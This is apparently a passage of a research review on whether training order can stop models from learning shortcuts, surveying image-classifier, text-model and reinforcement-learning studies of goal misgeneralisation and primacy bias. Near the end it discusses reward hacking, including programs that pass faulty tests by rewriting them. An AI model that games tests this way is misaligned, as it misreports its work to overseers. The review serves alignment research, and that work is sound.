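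### Difficulty order and cue order

Most curriculum studies can't show whether order prevents shortcuts, even when they control for content, because they sort examples by difficulty and measure speed or accuracy. A curriculum meant to prevent shortcuts has to sort examples by whether the cue is informative. Some reinforcement learning curricula use a third criterion, choosing environments by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. Accuracy on valid tests also doesn't always reveal a change in how soon reward hacking begins, such as the one Deng and colleagues found.

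Sorting by difficulty can produce the wrong order, because a salient cue makes an example easy. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) examines this with the photographs of land birds and water birds. In ordinary training, the network learned the photographs whose background matched the bird, which were the majority, faster than the rest, but this made it more prone to relying on the background. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang and Dziugaite (2023) proved in a theoretical model that a network's outputs early in training already separate the examples that contain the cue.

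Suppose the toy task has 10,000 images at *p* = 0.95, and a trainer ranks them by the loss of a network that has learned texture. The 9,500 images with matching textures have a low loss and come first, followed by the 500 conflict images. Texture therefore predicts the correct label on every image for most of the curriculum, so the easy-first order is close to the cue-first order that a trainer should avoid.

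Reversing the ranking doesn't produce a cue-free stage either. In the 500 conflict images, texture never matches the label, so it still rules out one class. With only two classes, that would be enough to predict the label perfectly. To make texture uninformative with four classes, the trainer would have to add about 167 matching images, assuming that the mismatched textures are evenly spread. The resulting 667 images may be too few to teach the network to recognise shapes.

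Yang and Dziugaite's method, SPARE, uses the early separation to group examples by the network's early outputs, then changes how often training samples each group. This changes the content of training, not its order, but the same groups could supply a cue-free stage without anyone labelling the cue. The approach depends on the network learning the cue first. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice, a popular method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, relies on the same assumption, which has lacked theoretical justification. If a network learns the intended feature first, the examples it gets wrong early may just be blurry or mislabelled, and a first stage built from them would teach it very little.

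## Image classifiers trained with the cue held back

Park and colleagues sorted their training data by how well the cue predicted the label, which most curriculum studies do not do. They trained image classifiers first with textures of varying reliability, then with a highly predictive texture, and ran conflict tests throughout. Early training with an unreliable texture helped in simple tasks, but on photographs, a single pass through the data with the highly predictive texture removed nearly all of the benefit.

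### Setting the match probability

As in the toy task, the match probability *p* is the chance that an image has the texture paired with its label. With *K* classes, texture is uninformative at *p* = 1/*K*, which is 0.10 for ten kinds of object. Park and colleagues also convert *p* into the information that texture carries about the label, in bits:

*I* = log₂*K* + *p* log₂*p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)).

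With ten classes, *I* is zero at *p* = 0.10, 0.13 bits at *p* = 0.25, 1.72 bits at *p* = 0.75 and 3.32 bits at *p* = 1. A texture that is right three times out of four therefore supplies only about half the information needed to identify the class.

Some of the experiments trained a whole network in stages, so that networks differed in their training history. Others fitted only a simple classifier on top of fixed image features, mostly taken from networks already trained elsewhere. These have a single training stage, so they can measure how readily a classifier relies on texture when both kinds of information are available, but they can't test the effect of training order. The fall from 58.9% to 0.5% on textured digits came from one of these single-stage experiments.

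### Shapes and digits

In the task with four shapes and four textures, Park and colleagues compared ordinary training with several staged schedules. Some schedules began with silhouettes, masks or edges, and one began with random textures. Starting with random textures raised the small convolutional network's accuracy on conflict images from 5.6% to 81.2% and lowered its accuracy on matched images by less than two points. The small transformer's accuracy on conflict images rose from 3.8% to 64.3% when it started with a mixture of structural images.

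These gains are large, but it's unclear how much of them comes from training order, because Park and colleagues do not report a run on the same images in shuffled order.

The digit experiment also lacks that comparison, but it shows how the result depends on *p*. Networks first trained on textured handwritten digits at one value of *p*, then made one pass through digits whose textures were highly predictive. The table shows how they classified conflict images afterwards.

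| Network | *p* in first stage | Digit answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.25 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.75 | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Convolutional | 1.00 | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Attention-based | 0.25 | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Attention-based | 1.00 | 48.0% | 40.1% |

After a first training stage in which texture always matched the label, the attention-based network still classified almost half of the conflict images by the digit. Premise 1, that a network relies on the more salient feature, is therefore only partly true for this network.

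### Photographs

For a harder test, Park and colleagues laid artificial textures over the photographs in CIFAR-10, with one texture for each of the ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, using three random seeds. After a first stage at one value of *p*, each network trained for up to 48 passes on images whose texture was highly predictive of the class. The table gives accuracy on conflict images, averaged over both networks.

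| *p* in first stage | Before the cue stage | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one pass, even the networks from the cue-free stage (*p* = 0.10) gave the texture's label on 82.7% of conflict images, up from 6.8%, so they scored below the 10% expected from random guessing. The networks that started at *p* = 0.75 gave it on 99.4%, so the cue-free stage slowed the switch a little. By 48 passes, all the networks gave the texture's label on every conflict image.

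Premise 3, that the protection lasts as long as the cue is available, is clearly false here. Park and colleagues conclude that a trainer must also keep the cue unreliable during later training, rather than rely on an early cue-free stage alone.

### Why the benefit disappeared so quickly

The most likely reason is that the first solution was weak. A network that gets 30.5% of conflict images right has barely learned to recognise the objects. The convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs reached about 91%. The overlaid textures make the task harder, but the first stage was probably still far from complete.

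The factor 1 − *q* from the account of gradient starvation is a rough measure of the remaining error, where *q* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For an untrained network with ten classes, the factor is 0.9. If the trained network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, the average factor was about 0.7 when the cue appeared. The first stage would then have removed less than a quarter of the error that drives the network to learn texture. In the linear model, the protection time grows exponentially with the strength of the first solution, so a solution this weak should not protect the network for long.

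*ShortcutProbe* (2025) proposes a method for finding and unlearning shortcuts. It also includes a theoretical result that a model is more likely to rely on a misleading attribute after training when the attribute is new to it, as shown by a high loss on the training data.

The amount of cue training may also explain part of the difference between digits and photographs. The digit results come after one pass through a dataset that Park and colleagues drew from a collection of only 1,797 images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If they used most of each, one pass through the photographs involved nearly thirty times as many images. The digit networks might also have switched to texture if they had trained for as many gradient steps.

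The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that a weak first solution gives almost no protection, but it doesn't show how much a strong one would give. A better test would continue the cue-free stage until the loss levels off, then count the gradient steps until the model misclassifies the conflict images. It would also use a more natural cue, because an overlaid texture with a fixed pattern for each class is probably easier to learn than most cues in real photographs. The result also comes from two fairly small networks with three seeds, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

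### Degraded images

As with the digits, Park and colleagues found that degrading the photographs did not help while texture still predicted the label perfectly. On CIFAR-10 with frozen features, classifiers got 56.9% of conflict images right when trained at *p* = 0.10, 11.4% at *p* = 1, and 5.6% at *p* = 1 with degraded images. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks, a degraded first stage left conflict accuracy at zero before the cue stage began.

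Degradation leaves *p* unchanged but makes the object harder to recognise, which can make the texture stand out more by comparison. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they removed the texture from the test images, classifiers trained on degraded images recognised 12.9% of the objects, compared with 35.6% for those trained on clear images with the same perfect texture and 65.9% for those trained at *p* = 0.10.

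Park and colleagues compared classifiers with similar accuracy on matched images to address the objection that those trained at a low *p* may avoid texture only because they have learned less overall. On features from one vision transformer, a classifier trained at *p* = 0.50 scored 89.4% on matched images and 72.5% on conflict images. A classifier trained on degraded images at *p* = 1 scored 89.1% on matched images and 3.7% on conflict images.

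Degrading images early in training can work if it removes the cue itself. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a ResNet-50 on photographs whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On a collection of 280,000 photographs, the share of shape answers on blended images rose from 32% with ordinary training to between 73% and 94%, depending on the settings. The settings that favoured shape most strongly tended to reduce ordinary accuracy.

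Most of this gain came from limiting contrast early in training. Ordinary training gave 34% shape answers, compared with 73% when only early contrast was limited and 41% when only sharpness was. Lu and colleagues found that the low-contrast parts of a blurred image carry mostly texture, while the high-contrast parts preserve the object's overall structure. Limiting contrast therefore removes much of the texture and keeps the shape, which is closer to withholding the cue than to degrading the whole image.

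They also trained a network with the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in shuffled order. It gave fewer shape answers than the network trained in the natural order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Both networks were trained on the same overall mix of images, so this is fairly direct evidence that order can matter. The test is milder than Park and colleagues' cue stage, though, because texture in ordinary photographs never becomes a perfect predictor.

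### Biased examples first or last in text

In an earlier experiment, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) varied the order in which language models saw biased examples. Their paper, *Less Learn Shortcut*, used a Chinese dataset in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word "biased" if it appeared at least three times and at least 80% of its examples had the same label. The word for "handy", for instance, appeared in 35 examples, 33 of them matching pairs. About 41% of the training examples contained at least one biased word.

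They fine-tuned three pretrained models (BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa) with the biased examples first, last or shuffled among the rest. When the biased examples came first, the loss fell faster than with shuffling, then rose slightly once the unbiased examples began. When they came last, the loss fell slowly at first and faster once the biased examples began. This supports the idea that models learn biased examples more easily.

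Du and colleagues report only training loss for the three orders, so their results don't show that any of them prevented the shortcut. They also repeated the order in each of the two or three passes through the training data, so a model that saw biased examples last in one pass returned to unbiased ones in the next.

Their own remedy instead changed the content of training by giving biased examples less weight in the loss. This raised BERT's accuracy from 68.0% to 69.2% on a test set designed to expose such shortcuts.

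### When further training leaves the mechanism in place

Fine-tuning often fails to remove a shortcut, even though one pass of training can overwrite a solution. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by examining which features two networks rely on and whether a simple path connects their weights. They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact. For example, two networks that ignore the background and depend on the object's shape are mechanistically similar.

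Two networks are *linearly connected* if mixing their weights in any proportion gives a loss no higher than the same mixture of their two losses. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, they must rely on different features. They prove this for a simplified model with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to keep a network linearly connected to its starting point, and in their experiments such a network usually kept relying on the same features.

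The researchers tested this by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with the box's position indicating the label. Networks trained first on data that included the box, then on photographs without it. In one test, 60% of the first-stage photographs contained the box, and a ResNet-18 then trained on 2,500 photographs without it at a medium learning rate (the size of each gradient step). It scored 75.7% on photographs without a box, but only 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When the researchers kept the box and replaced the photograph, the network gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

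A large learning rate could change which feature the network used. A first stage in which the box always indicated the label could also change it, because the network had then learned nothing useful about the photographs and had to start again.

This experiment trains the network with the cue first and on clean data second, which is the order the proposed remedy tries to avoid. The shortcut survives the clean stage because clean photographs contain no box, so they produce no error that would weaken the network's response to one. The linear model behaves the same way when the cue comes first and is absent later. In the opposite order, the cue is present in the second stage and using it lowers the loss, so gradient descent strengthens the network's response to it. The shortcut's survival through clean training therefore doesn't show that an intended solution will survive training with the cue.

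A trainer could still use the effect of the learning rate, perhaps by lowering the rate once the cue appears. In the linear theory, though, a lower rate only means that the model needs more steps to reach the same point. It would also slow down whatever the model should learn from the new data.

### Balanced data first, biased data second

Several studies have used the intended-first order to counter bias in datasets. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) generated synthetic images in which every class appeared equally often with every background, trained a classifier on them, and then fine-tuned it on biased real photographs. In one collection of animal photographs, each class appeared with its usual background in 95% to 99.9% of the training images. The table shows each classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and background.

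| Training data and order | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biased real images only | 30.6% |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2% |
| Both kinds mixed | 48.9% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6% |

This includes the comparison missing from Park and colleagues' experiments, and balanced-first training beat both the mixture and the reverse order. But the balanced images are synthetic and the biased ones are real. In a mixture, a network that can tell synthetic images from real ones can learn a separate background rule for each. Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images to a biased dataset can't remove every link between the label and the combination of background and image source. The reverse order has a different disadvantage, since it ends with synthetic images while the test uses real ones. Balanced-first training may therefore do better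 because it keeps the two sources apart and ends with real images, rather than because it protects against the shortcut.

Pretraining on synthetic images helped more when those images were balanced. On celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% after pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones. Balancing the images therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain.

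In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest scans. They pretrained on 40,000 synthetic scans balanced by sex, age and diagnosis, then fine-tuned on 585 real ones. For the worst-served group, predictions correlated with diagnoses at 0.52, compared with 0.16 when they mixed the same synthetic scans with 500 real ones. They attribute the difference to the training schedule. However, the staged classifier also used a tenth of the learning rate for the real scans, and the mixture had 80 synthetic scans for every real one.

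Ibrahim and colleagues' evidence on how long the benefit lasts is more useful here. Classifiers pretrained on balanced data outperformed those pretrained on scans with the real data's imbalance, whether the team then fine-tuned them on 1% of the real scans or on all 58,499. The effect of pretraining therefore persisted through 15 passes over a large second dataset. But the problem here was that some groups had few patients, which probably encourages a shortcut much less than a texture that gives away the label.

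### Freezing the first solution

A trainer can also stop the second stage from changing most of the network. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on an unbiased task and then on a biased one. In one version, half of the classes in the second task appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale. The researchers then measured how often adding or removing colour changed a correct answer on the first task to a wrong one. The second task's bias affected the first task most with ordinary fine-tuning and least when they froze the earlier weights.

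Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, applied this idea to balanced pretraining. They fine-tune only the last layer because, they argue, fine-tuning the whole network on biased data risks bringing the bias back. They compared this with Qraitem and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes the whole network, on datasets where 99.9% of the real images followed the bias. Both methods used the same unmodified image generator. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with last-layer tuning and 22.8% with full fine-tuning. On birds with misleading backgrounds, it was 69.9% and 57.3%. Freezing the earlier layers may not account for the whole gap, because the two methods also use different losses and, as Basu and colleagues note, full fine-tuning needs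 careful choice of settings.

Freezing alone did not protect the classifiers in Park and colleagues' experiments. Classifiers trained on frozen features with a perfectly predictive texture scored only 11.4% on conflict images. Those features came from general-purpose networks or raw pixels, with no earlier training to favour the object over the overlaid texture, so a new classifier could rely on whichever was more predictive. In Basu and colleagues' method, the frozen layers have learned from images in which the cue was useless, and the last layer starts from a solution that works without it. This suggests that freezing is most useful after a successful cue-free stage, although it also prevents the frozen layers from learning from the real images.

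## Early experience and lasting goals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine what it trains on next, so an early habit also changes the later data. This doesn't happen with an image classifier, which trains on the same images whatever it has learned. The first training stage could therefore matter more in reinforcement learning. This effect is central to premise 4, which concerns cues that the learner has to discover by exploring. Agents carry early goals into later training, but early training can also damage an agent, and it is easy to mistake that damage for protection against the misleading cue.

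### How a policy shapes its own data

Suppose an agent chooses between a familiar action and a new one that earns *d* more reward. It takes the new action with probability *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* is a score that training adjusts. Raising *z* increases the expected reward at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. This rate is 0.25*d* when the agent tries both actions equally often, but only 0.0099*d* when it tries the new one 1% of the time. With small gradient steps, an agent that starts at 1% needs about 108/*d* units of time to reach even odds, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,010/*d*. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability of the new action.

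Learning to exploit a loophole is similarly delayed when the policy rarely finds it. But the learning speeds up, because each increase in *p* produces more of the experience that drives the next increase.

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied this coupling between what an agent learns and what data it collects. They found that the coupling can force an agent to learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning several things in parallel would be better.

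An agent's habits can also create new cues. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how agents that repeatedly follow the same paths pick up correlations that hold only on those paths. Suppose an agent always collects a key before it reaches a door. It may learn to head for the exit whenever it sees the door, without checking for the key, and then fail when it starts next to the door without one. A training stage that starts without misleading cues might therefore develop them once the policy settles into a routine.

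### The primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *primacy bias* to the field, borrowing it from research on human learning. The term refers to an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms the rest of its training.

Nikishin and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) in their main experiments. SAC trains a policy together with a *critic*, a network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps training on random samples from it. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run. They let the agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training with one update per step. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps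 later.

A second experiment showed that an agent can collect adequate data and still fail to learn from it. The agent made nine updates per step and performed poorly on the same task. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, the new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals, while keeping the replay buffer. Across three algorithms, this raised the average score by 26% to 34%. SAC's score on a set of simulated robot tasks, for instance, rose from 501 to 656. Resets helped more when the agent made more updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. They made little difference on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance.

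Part of this bias comes from how much the agent trains on early data, rather than from those data coming first. If an agent samples uniformly from a growing buffer, the expected number of times it reuses a step collected at time *t* is proportional to log(*T*/*t*), where *T* is the length of training. In a run of a million steps, the agent reuses step 1,000 about ten times as often as step 500,000. Early steps would therefore have a large influence even if the network gave every sample equal weight.

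In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) attribute the failures to an unstable critic. They repeated the overtraining experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 steps of experience and 25,000 to 100,000 updates. The critic's estimates rose to extreme values during those updates, even for actions in the training data, where a critic that had merely overfitted would have been accurate. Agents could still learn afterwards, but they often had to unlearn the inflated estimates first, which took many samples. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's internal features to a fixed length, the estimates stayed reasonable and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training resumed. They also found that estimates could diverge at any point in training. At least some of what looks like a primacy bias therefore comes from this instability rather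 than from an early solution persisting.

### Poor learning is not protection

A primacy effect preserves whatever an agent learns first, whether or not it is useful. A trainer who teaches the intended solution first hopes the agent will keep it, but an agent that starts by overfitting to 100 steps of random movement has learned nothing worth keeping.

Researchers now usually discuss the primacy bias as part of a wider problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things as training goes on. A network that can't learn anything new can't learn a shortcut, but it may also lose the skills it already has.

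In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh experience and has no replay buffer. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, even though the task and its reward function never changed. By 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

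A weak response to a new cue could mean that the intended solution is protected, or that the agent has lost plasticity. Suppose an agent learns goal A, then shows little interest in goal B when trained in a setting that also rewards it. If A has blocked B, the agent should still pursue A competently and learn an unrelated goal C at a normal speed. If the agent has lost plasticity, it will learn C slowly too, and may be getting worse at A.

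Loss of plasticity also occurs in less extreme cases. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents in rounds, each with 100 new mazes. Agents that kept their weights between rounds eventually did worse than agents that started from scratch each round, even though all the mazes came from the same distribution. Penalising the distance between the current weights and their initial random values fixed this, but resetting only the last layer, which had helped elsewhere, did not.

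That remedy is a problem for a trainer who wants to protect a first solution. Penalizing distance from the weights at the end of the first stage preserves what the agent learned there, as in the linear theory, but penalizing distance from the random initial weights pulls the agent away from it. Full resets erase the solution from the network. The agent might relearn it from a replay buffer, but it would then be learning from a mix of old and new experience, with the cue already present.

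*AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown, and *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resets alone are not enough to remove the primacy bias. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to shrinking variation in the policy's actions. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes experiments with noisy sensors and motors. Plasticity loss was worst early in training, but unstable value estimates did more damage in the hardest settings. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of primacy bias to language models, where features from pretraining favour problems that the model already handles well.

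An older result is closer to the effect the proposed remedy relies on. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that networks tend to keep using features from earlier training if those are relevant enough to the new data, even when better ones are available. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, this lowered test accuracy but barely changed training accuracy. This tendency is usually unwanted, but it would be useful if the earlier feature were the intended one.

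### Maze agents with one or two goals

Unlike these experiments, Brown and Young's measured which goal an agent pursues. They used mazes simple enough to train agents on many different sequences of goals.

Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid with random walls and one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move, and the episode was cut off after 200 moves. The twelve possible goal objects combined three colours with four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps, leaving out blue because it would have mirrored red. This gave 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage. For the modelling described below, they added agents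 that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 test objects included a new colour and two new shapes, and made 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two rewarded features, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a rating for each agent, like a chess player's. Ratings fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

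An agent's preference for a feature, such as redness, was measured by averaging its ratings of all the objects with that feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. Another agent, trained on a red diamond, strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

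The two-stage agents showed three further patterns:

- **Persistence.** Agents kept valuing features that had appeared only in the first goal. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
- **Inhibition.** If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent that trained on a red object of another shape before the red cross ended up caring far less about crosses than an agent that trained on the red cross alone.
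- **Order effects.** Reversing the two stages could change the agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they did not.

Inhibition is the pattern most relevant to the proposed remedy. Teaching red first weakened learning about the cross, the most salient feature in the experiment. Red can stand for the intended feature here, and the cross for the misleading cue. The training curves suggest that learning weakened because some agents had little left to learn in the second stage. Most agents did worse for a while when the goal changed, but these agents earned nearly full reward from the start because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

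Persistence is weaker evidence than it may seem. In most second stages without a shared feature, nothing from the first goal was present, so the agent could not learn that blue objects no longer brought a reward. A linear model also keeps its old weights for absent features. An intended solution faces a harder test because it has to survive while a competing cue is present and rewarded.

### Why order matters when goals share a feature

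Brown and Young's model explains these patterns. It represents an agent by ten numbers, *w*, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is *v* = *φ* · *Sw*, where *φ* lists the object's features as ones and zeros, and the matrix *S* represents how salient each feature is and how much the agent confuses it with other features. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*v*)).

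In the model, training increases *p* + *τh*(*p*). The first term is the agent's success rate. The second is a bonus for unpredictable choices, where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) and *τ* sets the size of the bonus. The slope of *h* is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals −*v*. Applying the chain rule gives the gradient:

(1 − *τv*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *S*ᵀ*φ*.

The first factor acts as a residual and reaches zero when *v* = 1/*τ*. The second is the exploration factor from the two-action example and affects only the speed. The third is a fixed direction, so during one training stage the ten numbers move along a straight line. All the settings with *v* = 1/*τ* form a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and the line meets it at a right angle. Training therefore *projects* the numbers onto the hyperplane, meaning that it moves them to the nearest point on it:

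*w*ₙₑ𝓌 = *w* + *u* (1/*τ* − *v*)/|*u*|², where *u* = *S*ᵀ*φ*.

Blocking follows from the term 1/*τ* − *v*, which is smaller when the new goal shares a feature with the old one. The goal's features divide this remainder in proportion to their squared saliences. In the fitted model, these squares are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows the result as a percentage of the goal's final value, 1/*τ*. For simplicity, it assumes that all values start at zero and omits the smaller terms for confusion between features.

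| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 29 | 44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 66 | 29 |

Training on the red diamond first cuts the value of crosses from 66 to 29 and more than doubles the value of red. Reversing the stages leaves red at 71 but greatly changes the values of the other two features. If the first goal is a blue diamond instead, the red cross has no value when the second stage begins, so crosses reach 66 in either order. The model therefore reproduces the finding that order matters mainly when the goals share a feature.

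Blocking is only partial here because the agent splits the value it learns in the first stage between red and the diamond. The model predicts that a simple change, varying the shape in the first stage, would strengthen blocking. If the agent trains on red diamonds, red plus signs and red rings in turn until all three have their full value, red accounts for 73% of the value of each. The cross then gains about 18 instead of 29. Brown and Young did not try this.

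### How much order explains

The same study gives good evidence that order has a small effect overall. Brown and Young measured how far each model's predictions were from the agents' actual choices, with lower scores being better. Their full model, which accounts for order, scored 0.1513, while a version that treated both goals as if the agent had learned them simultaneously scored 0.1534. Random guessing scored 0.3679, so accounting for order provided only about 1% of the full model's improvement over guessing. A version that ignored the first stage scored 0.2041, which shows that the first goal clearly affected the agents' preferences, even though the fact that it came first mattered much less.

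Order may matter more than these results suggest, for two reasons. In 48 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, the goals had no feature in common, and the theory predicts almost no effect of order for those agents. Most test pairs also did not involve the feature whose value should have changed. When Brown and Young fitted the models only to single-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage ones, the gap was wider: the full model scored 0.1851 and the version without order scored 0.2018.

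Each agent was trained with only one random seed, so a difference between two particular agents could reflect chance, although averages over many agents partly make up for this. The study can't show how the remedy compares with mixing, because no agent trained on both goals in shuffled order. All second stages were the same length, so the results also can't show whether inhibition would wear off if training continued. The agents could always see the goal, which makes this an easier case than a loophole that the agent has to find.

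### The coin that moved

Brown and Young's tests build on a well-known video game experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which earned just as much reward in training. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It is the reinforcement learning counterpart of a shortcut, and moving the coin is a conflict test.

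In this test, an agent can pick up the coin by accident, a complication that image classification lacks. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Changing the content of training was an effective remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But a little variety was not always enough in another game, where Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and the agent learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear in a region around the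 corner, the agent still used location as a cue unless that region was quite large.

### Curricula that seek out failures

If a small share of revealing levels can correct the wrong goal, a trainer could look for such levels automatically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) do this using regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. An agent that goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when it is elsewhere. A second procedure, the adversary, keeps choosing high-regret levels for the agent to train on.

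Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why ordinary training can fail even with some revealing levels. Suppose the best score on every level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that is only accurate to within 0.01 may stop there. They prove more generally that the wrong goal remains possible whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the training error. They also prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a given distance of the minimum will score within that same distance of the best possible on any mix of levels. This is because an adversary can always choose the agent's worst level, so good scores on common levels can't make up for failures on rare ones. The guarantee assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level, although a weaker form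 holds without that assumption.

The experiments used three grid worlds, in which 0.001% to 10% of levels were revealing. With random sampling, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the worlds unless about 10% of levels were revealing. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer revealing levels. The most advanced method, which also edits levels to create new ones, was robust at every positive percentage tested when it had access to the exact best score.

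Without that access, the trainer has to estimate regret, for instance by comparing the agent's current score on a level with its highest so far. This estimate failed in the world where agents collect keys to open chests, one of the two where random sampling had needed about 10% revealing levels. Chests were rare in the revealing levels, so the agents seldom achieved a high score there by chance, and the method underestimated regret on those levels. The editing method then did worse than random sampling. When no revealing levels existed, the regret-based methods also had none to select, unless the edits could create some.

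This is a curriculum, since the choice of levels depends on what the agent has learned so far, but its benefit may not come from the order of the levels. The adversary raised the share of revealing levels in the training data, and random sampling also worked when that share was high enough. The approach is almost the reverse of the proposed remedy, because it supplies levels that penalise a wrong goal after the agent has developed one. It has a considerable advantage over planning a cue-free stage, because the trainer does not have to know the cue in advance.

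However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on the revealing levels, and reward hacking violates this assumption. If a program can pass faulty tests by rewriting them, the hack earns the highest possible score, so its measured regret is zero and the adversary has no reason to choose that problem again.

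## Task order and reward hacking in language models

Teaching a model the honest solution first leaves the loophole in place. The aim is for honest work to receive as much reward as the hack by the time the model discovers the hack. Whether this works depends mainly on how often the model already succeeds honestly and whether the hack receives more reward.

### The push towards a hack on one problem

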